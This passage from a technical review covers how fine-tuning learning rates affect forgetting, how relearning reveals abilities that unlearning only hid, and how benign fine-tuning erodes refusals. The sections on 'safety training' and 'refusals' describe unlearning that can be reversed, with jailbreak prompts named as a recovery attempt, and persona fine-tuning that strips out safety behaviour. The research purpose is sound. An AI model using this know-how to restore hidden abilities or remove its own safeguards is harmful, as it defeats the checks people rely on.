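Zhou designed a control for individual facts. The experiment trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium." The first version learned the correct fact. The second, the control, saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never together. The third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on a stream of unrelated new facts, and after 100 steps Zhou retrained each on the correct fact.

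The model relearned forgotten facts slightly faster than the control learned them. Over the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by an extra 0.177 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The earlier learning saved about 0.69 of an update. Zhou reports this as an 18% saving, dividing by the 3.7 to 4.0 updates needed for entirely new facts rather than by the control's own total. Having learned a wrong answer to the same question gave no measurable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning.

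The model had only partly forgotten the facts in this experiment. When retraining began, the once-known facts still led the control by about 0.4 in log-odds. The relearning advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for that lead, but the adjustment relies on extrapolation. An attempt to remove the lead completely came close only by severely damaging the model. Savings can also understate how much a model remembers when it has forgotten too little. At the start of the stream, Zhou's measure was strongly negative because the facts the model already knew had little room to improve.

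Zhou also cites a 2025 experiment in which Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a once-capable model to behave like one that had never had the ability. The once-capable model still recovered the ability faster than the other model learned it.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) had a more complete control in *Erased, but Not Gone*, though they studied image classifiers, not language models. They used several methods to make a small network forget one of ten image classes, and compared the results with ten networks trained from scratch without that class. They then retrained the networks on five images of the forgotten class until accuracy on new images of it reached 90%. The savings below use the midpoint of each range.

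| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs | Savings | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | – | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 35% | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 66% | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 90% | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – | – |

Before this retraining, all four unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero. SSD and POUR-D evidently left something in the network that made the class easier to relearn. SCRUB has the highest savings, but this is not evidence of memory, because its network gets every other class wrong and may be giving every input the same label.

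Comparing the networks' representations gave similar but less clear results. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of control networks, which were never trained on that class, had an average similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means identical. Similarity to these controls was 0.60 for SSD and 0.09 for Amnesiac. Yong and colleagues reasonably treat any such gap as a failure to match true retraining. But a large gap doesn't show that the old information is still there, because Amnesiac had the largest gap and never recovered.

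### Other explanations for fast recovery

A fine-tuned model might relearn a lost ability quickly only because it learns everything quickly. Zhou's design largely rules this out, because the previously learned facts and their controls went through the same later training. Few other studies check for it. They could teach the fine-tuned model and the model it is compared with something new to both, then compare how fast they learn it. The same check would help explain slow recovery, since a model that fails to relearn mathematics after harsh unlearning may have lost either the mathematics or most of its ability to learn anything.

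Related knowledge is harder to rule out as the reason for fast relearning. A model that has completely lost its French but still knows Spanish should relearn French faster than a model that knows neither. The ideal control has all the related knowledge and lacks only the ability being tested. Such a control is possible for an invented fact, or for an image class in a network small enough to train ten times. For a broad ability such as programming, it would require pretraining a second language model without any code, and that model would still differ from the first in many other ways.

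Probe results don't depend on how fast a model learns, but probes can find information that the model no longer uses. The facts that reappeared in OLMo 2 after one direction was removed are more convincing on this point, because the model itself produced the answers.

### The risk for safety training

Gentle training can make an unwanted ability undetectable by ordinary tests without removing it. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent on Yi-6B for 100 unlearning requests, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, and reduced the model's accuracy on the forgotten text to zero. Relearning brought back 78.2%, while rewording the prompts, using a known jailbreak, giving examples and compressing the weights brought back at most 0.03%.

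Fine-tuning can hide wanted behaviour just as easily. Zheng and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of an obedient persona cut its safety score from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. They take this as a sign that the original safety training had survived. It may have, but refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model without safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

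Harsher settings are a poor remedy because they tend to destroy useful abilities along with the unwanted one. The gradient-ascent runs that made forgetting irreversible in Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B also left the models unable to do school mathematics. There is also no obvious safe setting in between. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 100 requests, forgetting was fully reversible for Yi-6B on text but irreversible for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

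Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted removal with a method that updates only the most influential weights. At a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 50 requests, it lowered Yi-6B's accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8% on the forgotten text, and from 65.5% to 51.4% on the text the model was meant to keep. Retraining on unrelated data barely changed either score. But the researchers didn't retrain this model on the forgotten text, which had been the most effective way to restore the other models, so they describe the forgetting only as "seemingly irreversible".

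## Learning rates and run lengths reported to limit forgetting

Several recent papers report learning rates that preserve a model's old abilities, but the rates differ by a factor of ten or more. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that general abilities largely survived at 10⁻⁶ and fell sharply at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, saw little forgetting at 10⁻⁵ and sometimes at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found that 10⁻⁷ was the best rate in one sweep. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, asked whether training settings such as the learning rate explain why chatbots stop refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning.

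In the table, numbers separated by slashes are in the same order as the learning rates. Numbers with a plus or minus sign are changes in percentage points from the model before fine-tuning, and numbers without a sign are scores.

| Study and date | Model and new task | Optimiser, batch size | Tuning | Learning rates | Length | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | three models of 3–4 billion parameters, clinical calculations | – | full | 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁶ | best new-task checkpoint | 53.4% / 55.8% | 69.2% / 38.1% |
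| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | the same | – | LoRA | 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁶ | best new-task checkpoint | 18.1% / 26.6% | 49.0% / 48.3% |
| Joshi and colleagues, Nov 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | AdamW, 16 / 64 | full | 10⁻⁵ / 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 epochs | +25.1 / +26.1 | −1.4 / −10.7 |
| Joshi and colleagues, Nov 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | AdamW, 16 / 128 | full | 10⁻⁵ / 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 epochs | +12.1 / +9.3 | +0.6 / −33.0 |
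| Joshi and colleagues, Nov 2026 | Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | AdamW, 16 / 128 | full | 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁴ | 2 epochs | +6.2 / +4.3 | −2.7 / −24.0 |
| Cho and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B, stance | AdamW, 16 | full | 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁵ | 64 steps | +12.0 / +10.5 / −2.1 | −0.1 / −2.0 / −28.0 |
| Cho and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Qwen3-4B, stance | – | full | 10⁻⁵ | 1 epoch | +27.8 | −4.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, Aug 2025 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, instructions | AdamW, 16 / tuned | full | 2 × 10⁻⁵ / tuned | 1–10 epochs | 4.5 / 4.9 out of 10 | harmful answers 16.0% / 4.6% |

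No single learning-rate threshold fits these rows. The rate in the first row, 5 × 10⁻⁶, did a lot of damage, though it was the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried in their main sweep. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions at 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times higher, its scores on old abilities fell by only 1.4 points on average.

The choice of tests explains part of this disagreement. Lin and colleagues averaged three tests that require the model to write out an answer (instructions, school mathematics and code). In the main sweep by Joshi and colleagues, four of the nine tests of old abilities only require a choice between fixed answers, and scores on these fell little. At the highest learning rate, they fell by 3 to 8 points, while scores on the other five fell by 20 to 49. The same model could therefore show much more forgetting in one paper than in the other.

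### What a lower rate costs

Lin and colleagues chose new tasks that open models do badly, which left plenty to learn. In MedCalc, the model reads a patient note and works out a clinical value, such as a stroke-risk score. Its 10,100 training examples include worked reasoning. In ESCI, the model judges how well a product matches a shopping query. At each learning rate, they kept the checkpoint that scored best on the new task and only then tested that checkpoint's general abilities.

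On MedCalc, the higher of the two learning rates in the table raised the average score on the new task by 2.4 points but lowered the average on the old tasks by 31.2. For most purposes the gain doesn't justify the loss, but results differed between models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 5.1 points higher on MedCalc at the higher rate, while Gemma3-4B scored slightly lower. A developer who needed those five points might reasonably choose the higher rate, and the researchers acknowledge that lowering it can reduce performance on the new task.

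They also derived an upper limit on the damage. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, the rise in loss on old data is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the effective size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. As the steps shrink, the second term disappears and the first remains. This agrees with the experiments in which Marek and Cho found that smaller steps stopped helping below a certain rate.

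The largest safe step also depends on the number of hard tokens, which are words in the training answers to which the model assigned low probability. It is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the expected number of hard tokens per example. If a worked solution contains 25 of them and a bare label contains one, the label allows steps five times as large. Consistent with this, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was about as good as 10⁻⁶ in the experiments when the ESCI answers were only labels. The derivation assumes idealised updates, so it can help identify which datasets need a lower rate, but not what that rate should be.

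The same reasoning led to a method called TALR, which gives hard tokens less weight by multiplying each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model gave the token and τ is the median token loss in the batch. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2%. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁶ with ordinary fine-tuning helped far more, raising the general score to 69.2% with a MedCalc score less than a point lower.

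### Similar gains with very different losses

The tool-use row of the table is the clearest example of a large loss for a small gain. The harsher run scored 1.03 points higher on the new task, which is one question on the 97-question test, but lost 9.3 more points on the model's earlier abilities.

The two runs differed in batch size as well as learning rate. The gentle run used batches of 16 and the harsh run used batches of 64, so the gentle run took four times as many steps over two epochs. Summed over all steps, its learning rates come to 80% of the harsh run's total, so Adam could have moved the weights almost as far. In both Llama rows, the gentle run's total is 1.6 times the harsh run's, and the gentle run learned more while forgetting far less.

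That total was enough to explain the damage in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models, but it can't explain these results. Steps × rate², which Luo and colleagues found to track changes in representations, at least orders each pair correctly. It is 6.25 times larger for the harsh tool-use run and about 3 times larger for the harsh Llama runs. The batch size also changed, so these pairs don't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

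How far the weights move may not explain forgetting. Joshi and colleagues measured this distance in three ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. The loss on the new task didn't predict forgetting either. If the distance result holds up, the direction of the movement must matter a great deal.

On the chemistry questions, a third epoch at a low rate raised the new-task score slightly, with little change in retention, but the score stayed below that from two epochs at a higher rate. One extra epoch is a weak test of whether longer training can make up for a rate several times lower. Stopping the high-rate runs sooner would not have prevented the severe forgetting, because it began early.

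### How the choice of settings changes comparisons

Researchers often choose settings by the new-task score alone. When several settings score nearly the same, small random differences can decide which one they pick, and that choice may have caused a lot of forgetting. Readers may then blame the training method for forgetting that came from the settings.

Joshi and colleagues choose the run with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in average accuracy on old tasks. On the chemistry questions, this rule selected a run that gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 points on the old ones. Choosing by the new task alone selected a run whose gain was 2.2 points larger and whose drop on old tasks was 7.1 points larger.

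Joshi and colleagues tested the claim that supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting because it trains a model on answers it didn't write. On-policy methods, including reinforcement learning, train the model on its own answers. Howard Chen and colleagues had reported that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, led to much better retention than supervised fine-tuning. When Joshi and colleagues reran that comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with general-knowledge questions, GRPO gained 12.0 points and lost 1.2. The table shows that supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches did at least as well.

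On the same questions with Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO gained 8.7 points and lost only 0.1, both better results than the gentle supervised run's. The comparison was somewhat uneven because only supervised fine-tuning got new settings. The settings explain much of the reported gap between the methods, but probably not all of it.

A similar pattern appeared in a full sweep of supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues. In SDFT, the model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that is given the correct demonstration provides a training signal for each word. The two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but like supervised fine-tuning,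 it could cause severe forgetting at rates that gave good results on the new task.

Large losses still appear in new work. In October 2026, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reported that supervised fine-tuning had cut general scores by an average of 33.2 points. Given the Llama results, it would be unwise to treat such a figure as the normal effect of supervised fine-tuning without a sweep that also measures retention.

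Adding the two changes can hide a large loss on one old ability, because the one new task counts as much as nine old abilities together. A nine-point drop on a single old test lowers the total by only one point. In the chemistry run, the average loss of 1.4 points included a 9.0-point drop on following instructions, partly offset by a 5.8-point rise on code.

### Very low rates and failed runs

Even the score on a single test can hide forgetting. Cho and colleagues therefore also report retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. After one gentle run, 3.56% of the answers on four old tasks had changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely changed.

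In the Qwen3-1.7B sweep, retention fell steadily from 97.0% to 32.9% as the learning rate rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. New-task gains followed a much less regular pattern. They were 12.0 points at 10⁻⁷, 3.3 at 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10.5 at 10⁻⁶, 9.7 at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and −2.1 at 10⁻⁵. Each figure averages two runs, and the standard error at 3 × 10⁻⁷ was 5.1 points, so the sweep can't establish that 10⁻⁷ is the best rate for learning the new task. But 10⁻⁵ was too high in this setting, since the model got worse at both the old tasks and the new one.

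The gain at 10⁻⁷ is surprising, because 64 steps at that rate can move a weight by only about 0.0000064. A change that small may have shifted the model's preference among the three possible answers more than it taught a new skill. The change might also disappear in use, because Cho and colleagues tested a 32-bit copy of the model, and saving it in the common 16-bit format would round most weights of ordinary size back to their original values.

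The results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ conflict even within the paper. In a sweep with 256 training examples, or 16 steps, that rate lowered new-task accuracy for all three models on both tasks, including Qwen3-4B on stance classification. In a separate experiment with five runs, the same model at the same rate gained 27.8 points on stance classification and lost 4.3 points on old tasks.

Each run was scored only at its end, so it's hard to tell whether a 16-step run stopped during a temporary dip like the one in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Cho and colleagues state that their sweeps do not establish "a universal safe learning rate", and this caution is justified because a rate that ruined a model under one protocol worked well under another.

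### Refusals as an ability to preserve

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can also weaken a model's existing ability to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. With default settings, the model gave harmful answers to 16.0% of 520 harmful prompts. They then tuned the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before each step and so works much like a larger batch. With the tuned settings, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the prompts and followed instructions slightly better.

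At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, harmful answers fell from 15.6% to 8.6% as the number of epochs increased, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ they stayed common regardless of training length. The number of epochs would therefore be a poor guide to safety unless the developer also knows the learning rate.

The drop to 4.6% probably overstates the benefit because it was measured by keyword matching, which counts any reply containing a phrase such as "illegal" or "I cannot" as safe. When a language model judged replies to prompts designed to get around refusals, the tuned settings reduced harmful answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The score on harmless prompts fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so some of the extra safety may have come from being less helpful.

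The settings also do not account for all of the damage. Fine-tuning on about as many examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, produced no harmful answers by the keyword measure. The data can evidently matter as much as the learning rate, although no dataset was similar enough to safety training data for similarity to explain the difference.

The later experiments by Joshi and colleagues, which included two safety tests, support the more modest conclusion that good settings limited the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on chemistry and tool use, but not on bar-exam questions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.2% on WildGuardTest, which measures refusal of harmful prompts. With settings chosen for both gain and retention, it scored 75.1% after chemistry, 73.8% after tool use and 65.2% after bar-exam questions. The learning rate selected for the bar exam was also the highest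 of the three.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on the trade-off between safety and new capability. These limits depend partly on how similar the datasets are and on the shape of the loss around the safe model. They are compatible with the finding that ordinary settings cause avoidable harm, because a poor learning rate can leave a model well short of such a limit. A better learning rate can bring the model closer to the limit but not past it.

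Small differences in safety scores are unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found surprising variation in the scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A difference of two or three points between learning rates could easily come from that variation unless it appears across several runs.

### Learning rates for LoRA

Learning rates that suit full fine-tuning are usually far too low for LoRA. Lin and colleagues found that LoRA reached only 18.1% on MedCalc at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 26.6% at 5 × 10⁻⁶, less than half of what full fine-tuning achieved. In Wang and colleagues' circuit study, the usual LoRA rate was about 40 to 75 times the rates for full fine-tuning.

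Some arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank of the two small matrices and α is a scaling constant. B starts at zero and A starts with small random values. Suppose r and α are both 16 and the entries of A are about 0.01 in size. Adam's first step gives each entry of B a size of about η, the learning rate. Each entry of BA is then a sum of 16 products of size 0.01η with mixed signs, which is typically about √16 × 0.01η, or 0.04η.

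A full fine-tuning step would have moved the same weight by about η, so LoRA needs a learning rate about 25 times higher to match that first change. Later steps also enlarge A, and the factor depends on α and r. Even when both methods move the weights equally far, they may cause different amounts of forgetting, because LoRA can change the weights only in a few directions.

Evidence on whether LoRA protects old abilities is mixed. In one set of Kim and colleagues' experiments, LoRA cut harmful answers from 16.0% to 3.7%, but the score on harmless prompts fell by seven points. In Marek and Cho's experiments, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA's average general scores in the table are low largely because of Gemma3-4B, which scored exactly 12.41% at both learning rates. An identical score at two rates looks more like a problem with the answer format or the evaluation than like forgetting.

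Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PEFT-ARENA* that tests of LoRA and similar methods have concentrated on the new task and overlooked the abilities a model already had. LoRA learns the new task well at a learning rate that became customary through such tests, but whether that rate also preserves the model's earlier abilities has to be tested separately.

### Why a number does not transfer

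The same learning rate can produce very different amounts of change, and the LoRA calculation is an extreme case of this. Adam largely cancels the gradient's size, so knowing a safe rate for Adam is almost no help in choosing one for plain gradient descent.

Batch size matters because, over a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer steps. This may explain why Kim and colleagues found that larger batches protected refusals, while Joshi and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, models trained with batches of 16 learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches and forgot no more. Taking fewer steps helps when each step is harmful, but otherwise it wastes training time. The learning rate schedule has a similar effect because it changes the sum of the learning rates.

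Width matters because a neuron adds up contributions from all its inputs. If every input has size 1 and Adam moves each incoming weight by η in the direction that raises the neuron's output, the output rises by η times the number of inputs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one step raises it by 0.01 with 1,000 inputs and by 0.04 with 4,000. In real training, the weight changes don't all push the output in the same direction, but a wider model may still need a lower rate. The best rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were almost the same, but this is weak evidence against an effect of width because the larger model is only about 1.4 times as wide.

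Base models also differ in sharpness, so the same weight change damages some more than others. Abilities within one model may differ in the same way. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a chatbot's weights, its refusals disappeared while its general usefulness declined only slowly. A learning rate low enough to preserve conversational ability may therefore be too high to preserve refusals.

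The new task can affect how much a model gains with little forgetting, even when everything else stays the same. In Joshi and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the model could gain 35.6 points on chemistry while losing no more than 3 points on old tasks, but only 7.3 points on bar-exam questions under the same limit. It could gain 23.3 points on the bar-exam questions with a larger loss on old tasks, and no learning rate in the sweep avoided that trade-off.

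### A procedure for choosing the settings

The evidence supports sweeping the learning rate for each combination of model and task, with published rates as a starting point. The sweep should run from a rate at which the model barely learns to one at which old abilities clearly decline. Otherwise it's impossible to tell whether a model with a good retention score learned the new task while keeping its old abilities or hardly learned at all. The sweep should also allow more steps at lower rates.

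Joshi and colleagues describe a search for the learning rate and batch size that starts with the smallest batch and a middle learning rate. If old abilities fall by more than 2 points, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. The developer then takes the run with the best total of gain and retention and checks whether a larger batch improves it. Applied to their completed sweeps, this search needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for the bar exam were 2.7 points worse than the best.

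Testing old abilities during the run takes less computation with a small selection of tests. In the same experiments, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine abilities. The selection should include tests with free-form answers, where most of the damage appears, and developers should record which individual answers change. An acceptable average safety score may still hide too many serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often safety gets worse, and developers could apply a similar limit when they choose a checkpoint.

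Comparisons between learning rates or training methods should use checkpoints with the same new-task score, as Rofin and colleagues did with training loss. Each method needs its own sweep and several repeated runs. The final scores should come from questions that weren't used to choose the settings, but the 97 tool-use questions were too few to set some aside for this.

All of these steps measure behaviour, and none of the studies behind them traced circuits. Scores on fixed-choice tests stayed stable while free answers deteriorated, so some knowledge may survive, and Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats. A relearning test is also worth running when it matters whether an ability, especially a dangerous one, is gone or only hidden.
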